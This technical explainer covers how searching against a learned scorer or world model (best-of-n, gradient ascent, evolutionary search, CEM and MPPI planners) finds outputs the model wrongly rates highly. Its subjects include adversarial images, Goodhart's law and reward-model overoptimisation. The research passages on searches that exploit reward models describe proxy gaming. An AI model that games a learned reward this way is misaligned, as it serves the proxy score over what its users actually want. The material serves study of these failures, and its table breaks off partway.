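# Generating outputs versus searching for them when the learned model breaks under optimisation

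## What is the difference between generating an output and searching for one?

Machine learning means fitting a computer program, called a learned model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A learned model can help someone get a thing they want, such as a picture, a paragraph or a molecule that might work as a drug, in two ways. The first is to train a model on many such things and have it generate another. The second is to train a model to rate such things and then search for the one it rates highest. The two methods often give similar results when the demands are modest. The results differ when the search is thorough, because a model can rate ordinary cases accurately and still be badly wrong about the odd cases that only a thorough search finds.

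A scorer is a learned model that rates an input. A spam filter, for example, takes a message and returns a probability that it is junk. A generator samples outputs from an approximation of its training distribution, the source its examples came from, so it produces each kind of output about as often as that kind occurs there. Programs that turn a typed description into a picture are generators. A policy maps a situation to a distribution over actions. In a self-driving car, a policy takes the camera's view and assigns probabilities to actions such as braking or holding the lane. If it was trained to predict what a human driver did next, it is an imitation policy. A world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action, such as where the car will be half a second after a given turn of the wheel. These categories overlap. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots,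 is a generator of text, and it is also a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next word or piece of a word.

When developers report that a scorer is accurate, they nearly always mean that it is accurate on average over the training distribution. They hold back some of the examples, run the model on those, and average its errors. Take a face classifier, a scorer that returns its confidence that a picture shows a face. If it errs on 1 per cent of the held-back photographs, that figure describes photographs like those in the collection, with each sort weighted by how often it occurs. An error on a sort of picture that never occurs does not affect the average. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, states that machine learning works very well when every example comes independently from the same distribution, and that it can do very poorly when that assumption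 fails.

An input is in-distribution if the training data had enough examples like it for the model to learn to be accurate on such inputs and for its developers to test it on them. Very few possible inputs are in-distribution. For example, a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible pictures therefore has more than 470,000 digits, and nearly all of those pictures are random static.

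### Two ways to get a picture of a face

Suppose someone wants a picture of a face. They can draw one sample from a generator trained on photographs of faces. This is direct generation, which has no step that looks for the highest score. They can instead search for a picture by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the face classifier is maximally confident, usually by gradient ascent. In gradient ascent, a computer works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the classifier's confidence, changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction, and repeats this hundreds of times.

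The generator produces an image that could pass for an ordinary photograph of a person. The pixel search typically produces an image that gets a near-perfect score from an ordinary classifier but looks to a person like noise or a smear of face-like fragments.

The search worked as intended, since its task was to raise the proxy score, which is the score the learned model gives an output. The person wanted true quality, meaning how good the output is. A picture with a near-perfect score and no face in it is an adversarial input, meaning one on which a model is badly wrong and which somebody found by optimising against that model. Often the proxy score and true quality rise together at first, and over-optimisation means pushing the proxy score past the point where true quality begins to fall. A model is robust if it stays accurate even on inputs that a search selected by optimising against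 it. A model can be accurate on average without being robust. According to the online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a function that is right virtually all the time on natural inputs is still not safe for driving an enormous search. Writers on AI safety disagree about what the face example proves about AI agents, though they do not seem to dispute that the search produces such pictures.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

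Search, in the sense that matters here, is any procedure that compares or adjusts candidates to raise a score. The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a more general way of drawing the contrast, with a pair of terms from Bayesian statistics. In Millidge (2022), *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a direct optimiser meets a problem and computes, then and there, the output that maximises some objective. An amortised optimiser has learned a mapping from problems to solutions beforehand and simply applies it. The notation in Amos (2022), *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, lends itself to writing both down. Direct optimisation is

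y⋆(x) = argmax_{y∈Y} s(y; x)

Here x is the problem, such as a request, a chess position, or the present state of a robot. Y is the set of all outputs the procedure may consider, and y is any one of them. The objective s(y; x) is the score of output y as an answer to problem x. The semicolon separates y, which the search may vary, from x, which stays fixed. The expression "argmax" with y∈Y beneath it means "the y in Y for which the following quantity is largest", and y⋆(x) is that output. (Amos writes the problem as minimising a cost f, which is equivalent when f = −s.) In the face example, Y is every possible picture and s is the classifier's confidence.

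Amortised optimisation takes two steps, and only the first of them optimises anything:

θ⋆ = argmin_θ E_{x∼p} [ L( g_θ(x), a(x) ) ]

output for a new problem = g_θ⋆(x_new)

Here g is the learned model and θ is its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so g_θ(x) is the model's answer to problem x with those parameters. The recorded answer in the training data is a(x), which may be an exact optimum that a slow method computed earlier or just what a skilled person did. The loss L measures how far the model's answer is from the recorded one. For a model that gives a distribution over answers, L is large when the recorded answer had low probability. E with x∼p means the average over problems x drawn from the training distribution p, and "argmin" selects the parameters θ⋆ with the smallest average loss. In use, the model takes a new problem x_new and outputs an answer.

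The first formula optimises over outputs, at the moment of use, for one problem. The second optimises over parameters, during training, for thousands or millions of problems at once, and the objective is not used again after training ends. Amos uses "amortised" in its bookkeeping sense of spreading out a cost, because training takes a lot of computing but each later answer takes little. In one of his examples, which involves finding compact codes for pictures of handwritten digits, a learned model handled a batch of 1,024 problems about 25,000 times faster than a solver starting from scratch, in 0.4 milliseconds against some 8 seconds, at equal quality. However, amortisation requires a lot of data. Millidge points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing, whereas an amortised player would have to train on millions of games.

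He also considers what each would do with unlimited computing power. The direct optimiser would find the true maximum of its objective. The amortised one would arrive at the best possible estimate of which answers its training data support, but would go no further because it only models that data. Extra computing therefore brings the direct optimiser closer to the maximum, which is purely beneficial if the objective is exact, as it is in chess. It is much less clear that anyone should want the maximum if the objective is itself a learned scorer.

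Two complications keep "amortised" from meaning "harmless". The first has to do with how the model got its training. Imitating recorded answers is only one option, which in robotics goes by the name of behavioural cloning. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* also covers objective-based training, where there are no recorded answers and the procedure adjusts θ so that g_θ(x) itself scores well on average. Much of reinforcement learning (training by reward) works this way. The finished policy answers in a single pass and looks just like an imitator from outside, but its training was a long search for a high score, and if the score came from a learned model then the search has already taken place against that model. Direct generation is therefore narrower than amortised optimisation, since it requires a generator that approximates its training distribution. (The word "direct" is unlucky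 here: direct generation belongs on the amortised side, and direct optimisation is search.)

A network trained to reproduce solutions might also learn to carry out a small search internally, because for some problems that is the best way to get the answer right. Millidge allowed for this, but he thought the fixed number of steps in one pass through a network made a powerful internal search hard to build. He was less sure this applied to systems that feed their own output back in as input. He was writing in 2022, before developers began training language models to produce long chains of reasoning, but he already described prompting a model to reason step by step as a very basic form of direct optimisation.

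### Between the two ends

Most working systems mix the two, and the mixture can be a matter of degree in a quite literal way. Let a learned model supply a first guess y₀ = g_θ(x), and then improve it K times by the rule

y_t = y_{t−1} + α ∇s(y_{t−1}; x),  t = 1, …, K

where ∇s is the direction in which changing y raises the score fastest and α is the size of each step. With K = 0 the answer is the learned guess. With K very large the guess matters less and less, and the scorer more and more. Amos uses the term "semi-amortised" for models that contain steps of this kind and learn with the steps in place. In the face example, one would draw a face from the generator and then let gradient ascent work on its pixels for as long as one dared.

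Best-of-n sampling combines generation with a mild form of search. It draws n samples from a generator and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. With n = 1 this is plain generation. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how, as n grows, the expected score rises and the results drift away from the generator's usual output, which serves as the base distribution for measuring the drift. The scorer only chooses among pictures that the generator made without its influence.

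Guided sampling uses the scorer earlier, during generation. Many image generators start from noise and remove a little of it at each step. Guidance adds a small push to each step in the direction that raises the score. A strength setting controls the push. At zero the result is an ordinary sample, and at high settings the procedure resembles gradient ascent on the pixels.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combines tree search with a learned policy. Tree search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, which soon branch into too many sequences to examine them all. The learned policy proposes the few moves worth examining at each point, and a learned value function estimates how good a position is without playing the game to its end. Millidge counts AlphaGo as a direct optimiser at its core that relies heavily on amortised parts. The search still chooses the move, but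 it starts from the plausible moves that the policy proposes.

### Measuring optimisation pressure in bits

Comparing these methods requires some measure of how hard each one pushes. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring candidates, and the customary unit is the bit. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take the outcome that a process achieved and find the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good. The optimisation power is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction:

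bits = log₂ (1 / fraction at least as good)

An outcome in the top half of a pool represents 1 bit of optimisation, and one in the top eighth represents 3 bits. For best-of-n, the natural pool is the generator's own samples. The best of n samples falls, on average, at about the top 1/n of that pool, so it represents about log₂ n bits. The best of 10,000 represents about 13.3 bits, and each doubling of n adds one more. By the arithmetic in *How to measure optimisation power*, a solution that would take a million random tries to match represents 19.9 bits, less than 7 bits more for a hundred times as many tries.

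The number of bits depends on the pool used for comparison. If the pool is random pixels instead of the generator's samples, a single unselected face from the generator already represents an enormous number of bits, because random pixels almost never form a face. Bits also do not measure quality. As *How to measure optimisation power* warns, a solution can be extremely hard to find and hardly any better than an easy one. With a learned scorer, more bits can even mean a worse output, because they measure selection for the proxy score, and true quality may fall as that score rises.

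A second measure compares whole distributions. The KL divergence from a base distribution to a new one is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio

probability under the new distribution / probability under the base

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the new one concentrates on outputs the base would rarely produce. It is measured in bits with base-two logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the KL divergence as log n − (n−1)/n nats, so reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000. For n = 10,000, the formula gives 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits, somewhat less than the 13.3 bits from the simpler count, log₂ n.

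Beirami and colleagues proved that this widely used formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. At most, best-of-n can pick the higher-scoring output every time, which is a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the n samples almost never include the same output twice, as with long texts or pictures and a moderate n. Methods with equal divergence can also have different effects. OpenAI found that, at small divergences, best-of-n yields more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning.

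The same paper's formula for best-of-n also shows how tightly the method stays tied to its generator. If no two outputs have the same score, the probability that best-of-n returns a particular output y is

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The gap between F(y) and F⁻(y) is the generator's own probability of producing y, and a little algebra shows that the whole expression cannot exceed n times that gap. Keeping the best of 10,000 faces can thus make a strange picture at most 10,000 times as likely as it was. Gradient ascent on pixels has no such ceiling. It can begin in noise and finish at a picture that the face generator would not produce in any number of samples that anyone could afford to draw.

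## Why does searching against a learned model lead to outputs it is wrong about?

Gradient ascent on the pixels of a picture usually doesn't produce an excellent photograph of a face, though it could, since such photographs also get high scores. There are three reasons. First, choosing the highest score favours inputs whose scores happen to be too high, as well as good ones. Second, a thorough search leaves the region where training kept the model's errors small. Third, when an input consists of many thousands of numbers, tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the score.

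### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a scorer is right on average but rates some candidates a little too high and others a little too low. The candidate with the highest score is then likely to be one it overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is off by a standard normal error (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the highest estimate will still average 0.85, so the expected disappointment, or the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, is 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some simulation figures in the original paper, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the gaps between the true values widen.

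Now let the candidates vary in quality. Let V be a candidate's true quality, X the scorer's error and U = V + X the proxy score, with V and X independent and both standard normal. The variance of U is 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.414. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.414 ≈ 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is quality:

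E[V | U = u] = u / 2

The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of its score is error. Still, only about one in 90 candidates in the pool is that good. A perfect scorer would have found one worth 3.24. More search also helps, because the best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. The optimiser's curse alone therefore leads people to expect too much of the winner, but it doesn't make the winner worse as the search grows.

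Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. Here the adjustment halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the same candidate on top. It changes the choice only if the scorer is less reliable about some candidates than others. For example, a score of 5 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5 and wins. Adjusting for such differences requires knowing how large the errors are for each kind of candidate, which is hard for candidates unlike anything in the training data.

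### Heavy-tailed errors

The halving rule also depends on the error being normally distributed. Very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, because the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Keep V standard normal, but let the error follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as 1/x³. For high scores, the average quality is then approximately

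E[V | U = u] ≈ 4 / u

which falls as the score rises. To see why, consider two candidates that both score 100. One has quality 0 and an error of 100, and the other has quality 1 and an error of 99. An error of 99 is only about 4 per cent more likely than an error of 100, so the high score is almost no evidence of higher quality.

In this example, the best of ten candidates typically scores about 2.5 and is worth about 0.9. The best of 1,000 typically scores about 12 and is worth about a third. The best of a million typically scores about 117 and is worth about 0.03, hardly better than a candidate picked at random. The fall is not caused by this error's larger variance (3, compared with 1 for the standard normal error). With a normal error of the same variance, the best of 1,000 would be worth about 1.6 and the best of a million about 2.4.

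If a model's score is the sum of an output's true quality and the model's error, the distribution of the error affects what a high score is likely to mean. When quality and error are independent standard normal variables, a total of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from 2 and 2 as from 0 and 4, so a high score tends to combine good quality with an error in the output's favour. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from one extreme error on an output of ordinary quality.

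Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for a search that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold t, with error and quality independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the tail of quality is lighter by more than a factor of t, the expected quality of the accepted candidates returns to the pool's average as t grows. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. They call the first case "catastrophic", although it means only that the accepted candidates are no better on average than unselected ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows a compatible result for power-law tails. When the error has a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated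 among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues examined whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors, using two reward models, which learn to score a chatbot's replies from human judgements. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-generated texts looked approximately normal, which suggests that its errors are light-tailed. If such errors are also independent of quality, quality should keep rising as a search pushes the score higher. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that true quality eventually falls when a search optimises against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are not independent.

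Selection can fail when the scorer's errors depend on quality, even if the tails are light and the scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. In an example from the same paper, quality is standard normal and the scorer is exactly right about candidates whose quality is outside the range from −1 to 1. Within that range, it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores belong to these mediocre candidates, because the scorer can overrate only them. Kwa and colleagues say that quality approaches 0 as the score rises, but it should approach 1, since selection still favours the better candidates within the range. Even so, about 16 per cent of unselected candidates have a quality above 1.

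Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out which kinds of dependence do harm. Suppose quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and quality varies more than the error. The average quality of candidates scoring above a high threshold m is then about

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

so more selection still helps. (With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula gives the halving rule.) The score does become less informative among the selected candidates. In the worked example, its correlation with quality is 0.71 in the whole pool and under a third among the top thousandth.

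They also constructed a case in which selection does worse than chance. Quality is never negative and averages 1, and the large, heavy-tailed errors fall mainly on poor candidates. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the average quality of the accepted candidates to a quarter, and as the threshold rises further, the average keeps falling towards zero, the worst possible value. Essays might behave like this if a scorer meant to reward knowledge also rewards padding, and the writers who know least pad the most.

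### Leaving the training distribution

So far the error has been a random number attached to each candidate. The error of a learned scorer is actually a fixed function of the input. Let s(y) be the score of output y, q(y) its true quality and p the training distribution. The accuracy that developers report is then, at best, a bound on an average:

E_{y∼p} |s(y) − q(y)| ≤ ε

A search looks for the y with the largest s(y) among all possible outputs, and this inequality does not limit the largest error among them. Let B be the set of outputs that the scorer overrates by at least D. The inequality implies that p(B) is at most ε/D, so if ε is 0.01 and D is 1, at most 1 per cent of the training distribution lies in B. But B can contain any number of outputs if they rarely or never occur in training. It could include almost all the pictures that look like static. Correcting the scorer's errors on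 them would hardly change its average error, so training exerts almost no pressure to do so.

A low average error is less of a guarantee the further a search can move from the outputs it was averaged over. Suppose a model's scores are off by ε on average for outputs drawn from a distribution p. If the generator matches p, best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under p, so the average error of the outputs it returns is at most nε. With ε = 0.01, that bound is 0.1 for the best of ten and 1 for the best of 100. If quality and scores run from 0 to 1, a bound of 1 guarantees nothing, because no error can be larger than that. Gradient ascent from random noise has no such bound, and a planner that searches a world model for the best predicted future can run into the same problem.

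This shows that a search can select bad outputs, but not that it must. The argument that it usually will is less formal. Strange inputs vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and a single strange input that scores higher than the best ordinary one is enough to mislead a search for the maximum. Whether such an input exists depends on how the model extrapolates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds two qualifications. A large error far from the data is harmless if it is the same for every candidate, because the scorer still ranks them correctly. A scorer can also have a serious flaw close to the generator's usual output, which a search can exploit without moving far from that output.

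### The fooling images of 2014

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the classic demonstration that a search can select strange inputs. It used two image classifiers that were already trained. One was a version of AlexNet, a well-known network, trained on 1.3 million examples to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its top-ranked class was wrong for 42.6 per cent of test photographs. The other, LeNet, recognised handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94 per cent.

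They then searched for pictures with an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, it kept the picture that had so far received the highest confidence. At each step, it made random changes to one of the existing pictures and ran the network on the result. The new picture replaced the kept picture for any class in which it received higher confidence. In one version of the experiment, the changes were to individual pixels. In the other, each picture came from a small program that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce patterns with symmetry and repetition.

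In fewer than 50 generations, the search produced pictures that the digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence but that looked nothing like digits to a person. The photograph classifier was harder to fool by changing pixels. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes had a picture rated at 99 per cent or more. With the pattern-making programs, the median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on natural images. Most of these pictures were also unrecognisable, though many contained a feature of the labelled object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

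On a website where people chose which pictures to breed from, the same kind of pattern-making program had produced pictures that both people and the network could recognise. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would do the same. It did not, apparently because a few distinctive features were enough to raise the score.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier of this kind estimates the probability of each label given a picture, and has to divide all possible pictures among its classes. The region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the region that photographs of baseballs occupy, and a picture deep inside the "baseball" region can get very high confidence while resembling no photograph. They suggested that a model that also estimated the probability of the picture itself might be harder to fool, since it could lower its confidence when a picture was improbable.

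Nguyen and colleagues also added the fooling images to the training data with their own label. After 15 rounds of retraining, the digit classifier still gave 99.99 per cent confidence to new images found by evolution. But a single round lowered the photograph classifier's median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The researchers suspected that the computed patterns were easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits, so some of this improvement may have been specific to such patterns. Both networks are long obsolete, and these figures do not show how easy it is to fool a current vision model.

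### Many small changes

Some adversarial inputs look almost exactly like an ordinary photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that begins with the simplest possible scorer, a weighted sum of its inputs:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

Suppose someone may change each input number by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, they add e wherever the weight is positive and subtract e wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total increase is

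e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

If the average size of a weight stays the same, this grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input is still e.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, each weight in a linear scorer has a size of 0.01, and every value shifts by e = 1/255 in the direction that raises the score. That shift is a single step of brightness in an ordinary image file, so no one could see the difference, but the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a face, that is enough to raise the scorer's confidence from 5 to 95 per cent.

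Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because about half push the score up and the rest push it down. Their total effect has a standard deviation of about 0.015, which would typically move the confidence from 5 per cent to about 5.07 or 4.93 per cent. The coordinated change has an effect 388 times as large as that standard deviation (388 is the square root of 150,528). So a scorer can pass every test with random noise and still be extremely sensitive to a particular pattern of tiny changes.

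Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost like weighted sums because designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. They tested this by computing whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the network's error, then shifting all the values at once in their harmful directions. When they shifted the pixels in images of handwritten digits by a quarter of the brightness range, one type of network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A different type, which responds strongly only near particular stored points, still made many mistakes, but its average confidence in them was 1.2 per cent.

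The linear explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's response changes slope along a line between two inputs. If the explanation were exactly right, the slope would stay constant between an image and its altered version. Instead it changed, and significantly more often in the harmful direction than in a random one, so the network is not simply linear around each image. This result probably does not rule out many small changes adding up to a large change in the score, which requires only that most of them keep pushing the score the same way. The success of a single coordinated shift suggests that they do.

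### Goodhart's law

Researchers often discuss these effects as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, summarised in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), distinguishes four forms. Regressional Goodhart, where the proxy equals the goal plus some discrepancy, is the optimiser's curse; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Extremal Goodhart, where the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values, corresponds to leaving the training distribution. Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* illustrates this with answer length: informative answers may tend to be long, so a scorer learns to reward length, and selection then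 yields answers that are longer but no better. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that deliberately games the measure, so it does not cover gradient ascent on a picture, even though the result is called an adversarial input. The taxonomy has no category for sensitivity to many small changes. The extremal form is closest, since the altered picture follows a pattern absent from the data, but the picture hardly looks extreme to a person.

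### Sampling, evolution and gradient ascent

Search methods differ in how easily they reach inputs that a model is wrong about. Sampling finds only the errors that are reasonably common in whatever it samples from. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this by giving 1,000 pictures of random noise to a network that sorted small colour pictures into ten classes. The network assigned more than 50 per cent confidence to some class for 93.4 per cent of them. It labelled nearly half of these mistakes as frogs, so sampling could find a false frog almost at once, but it labelled none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks.

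Evolutionary search can build on partial successes, so it can reach inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. It can be used on a model whose inner workings are hidden because it needs only the scores. But a score doesn't show which of the thousands of input values to change next, so the search's success depends on the kinds of changes it makes. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues had much more success with pattern-making programs, where one mutation can change the whole picture in a coordinated way, than with changing pixels separately.

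Gradient ascent gets the missing information directly, since one backward calculation through the network gives the effect of every input value on the score. Starting from random noise, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step produced an image the network misclassified as an aeroplane 24.7 per cent of the time. Aeroplanes were the hardest class, and the average over all ten was 75.3 per cent. They contrasted this single step with the tens of thousands of generations that evolution had needed, but acknowledged that the task may get harder with more classes. On the 1,000-class network, Nguyen and colleagues needed repeated gradient steps, which also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence.

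Gradient ascent requires access to the model's parameters, and the inputs must be able to change by small amounts. Text changes by whole words or pieces of words, so a search over text has to use the gradient as a guide to which ones to swap. Kwa and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of such a search against a reward model. The best text it found had a probability of about e^−1340 under the chatbot that served as the base distribution, so no feasible amount of sampling would have produced it. Its reward was only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own output. The researchers could have obtained a far larger gain at the same KL divergence by selecting high-scoring texts from the chatbot's output.

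## What happens when a planner searches through a learned world model?

A robot that plans with a learned world model searches for actions instead of pixels. The model predicts where each of many action sequences would lead, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted result. A sequence can score well because it would reach the goal or because the model is wrong about it. Researchers can find out which by running the chosen actions in a simulator, so studies of planning have produced some unusually direct measurements of over-optimisation.

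### How planning works

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to the position it occupies in a photograph. A typical planner works like this:

1. An encoder, which is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, converts the current camera image into a latent state z₀ and the goal photograph into z_g.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_H.
3. The world model f predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on: ẑ_t = f(ẑ_{t−1}, a_t), starting from ẑ₀ = z₀.
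4. The planner computes the predicted cost ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal.
5. It uses the costs to make better proposals and returns to step 2.

The predicted cost is a proxy score with its sign reversed, since lower is better. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the cost is the average of the squared differences over 327,680 numbers, 1,280 for each of 256 image patches.

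Planners differ mainly in step 5. The cross-entropy method (CEM) typically draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, fits a new normal distribution to those and draws again. After 30 iterations, it returns the mean of the last distribution as its plan. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples sequences but averages all of them with weights proportional to exp(−cost/λ), so those with the lowest cost dominate the average when λ is small. Gradient-based planning starts from a single sequence and adjusts all its actions by gradient descent to lower the predicted cost, much as gradient ascent adjusts pixels to raise a score.

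Most robots carry out only the first action or first few actions of a plan, then take a new camera image and plan again. This is called model predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan because the next search starts from the robot's real position, but it also makes bad plans harder to notice in the results.

### Longer searches can produce worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM's current plan in a simulator after every iteration. Their main example used DINO-WM, a publicly released world model, on a task called Wall, in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30. Between those points, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost, which compares the goal with the picture the simulator actually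 reached, rose. When the search ran for 60 iterations, the success rate fell to 0.28.

They also ran 50 candidate plans from the same iteration to compare predicted cost differences with real ones. At iteration 10, about 85 per cent of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20 only 44 per cent did, so CEM was selecting mostly on model error. This proportion fell as the search continued, whereas in the simplest version of the optimiser's curse, with normal errors, it stays at half however long the search runs.

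In a broader test, Tian and colleagues took the problems that at least one iteration's plan had solved and calculated the percentage that the final plan failed. This was between 14 and 68 per cent in seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, and at most 8 per cent in the other six. The seven include both CEM and MPPI and all three world models tested. A problem counts as solved even if only one iteration's plan happened to work, so the percentage partly reflects plans that fluctuate between success and failure. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, CEM's final plan failed 16 per cent of the problems solved earlier, but its success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.64.

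Much of the trouble on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the stored positions, and the model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the position. CEM exploited this by planning actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and its losses fell from 52 to 5 per cent. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal. Four of the seven combinations with heavy losses involve Wall, so the headline figures may overstate how common the problem is in world models with clean data. But the mistake can't explain the losses on Cube or Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm.

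### Why the failures are hard to prevent or detect

One possible remedy is to forbid actions outside the range of the training data. This raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.52 on Wall but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube. Without this restriction, only 3 per cent of the planned actions on Cube were outside the range. The bad plans there combined actions within the range into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

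Other work confirms that world models can be badly wrong about ordinary-looking inputs. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched only among starting conditions and actions that the environment allows, without adding any artificial disturbance. They used a grid of 12,016 such inputs for PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Their search found an error above a high threshold in 54.7 per cent of runs of 64 tries, compared with 10.9 per cent for random search. They don't claim that inputs that cause large errors are common in use, but a planner can find them through search even if they are rare.

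Tian and colleagues then tried to pick out the failed plans without running them. They scored each warning signal by the probability that it ranked a failed plan above a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing, because the model predicted realistic final states for plans that failed. The best of several other novelty measures reached 0.63. The size of the actions worked about as well as that on Wall, but hardly at all on Cube.

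### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A picture of static offers nothing to compare with the classifier's verdict, but a plan comes with both its actions and the states they supposedly lead to. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check trains a small network g to look at two consecutive states and work out the action that connects them. During planning, it applies g to the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match:

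r(a) = average over t of ‖ g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t) ‖²

new cost = predicted cost + λ r(a)

These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state. The check therefore compares only s(a_t), the sum of the actions in block t. It helps when a bad plan matches its own prediction so much less closely than a good plan does that the difference outweighs the bad plan's lower predicted cost. On Wall, the planned movements were larger than those in the predicted states.

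With the check, CEM's final success rate on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.76. Planning took 0.2 per cent longer, and the world model was unchanged. Stopping CEM at its best iteration would have raised the rate to only 0.56. Penalising disagreement among five separately trained predictors, a common precaution in robotics, raised it to 0.61. The table shows the results for all thirteen combinations without replanning. For MPPI, it gives the losses for the average plan and the success rates for a sampled plan.

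| Task | Planner | World model | Success alone | Success with check | Solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
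| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
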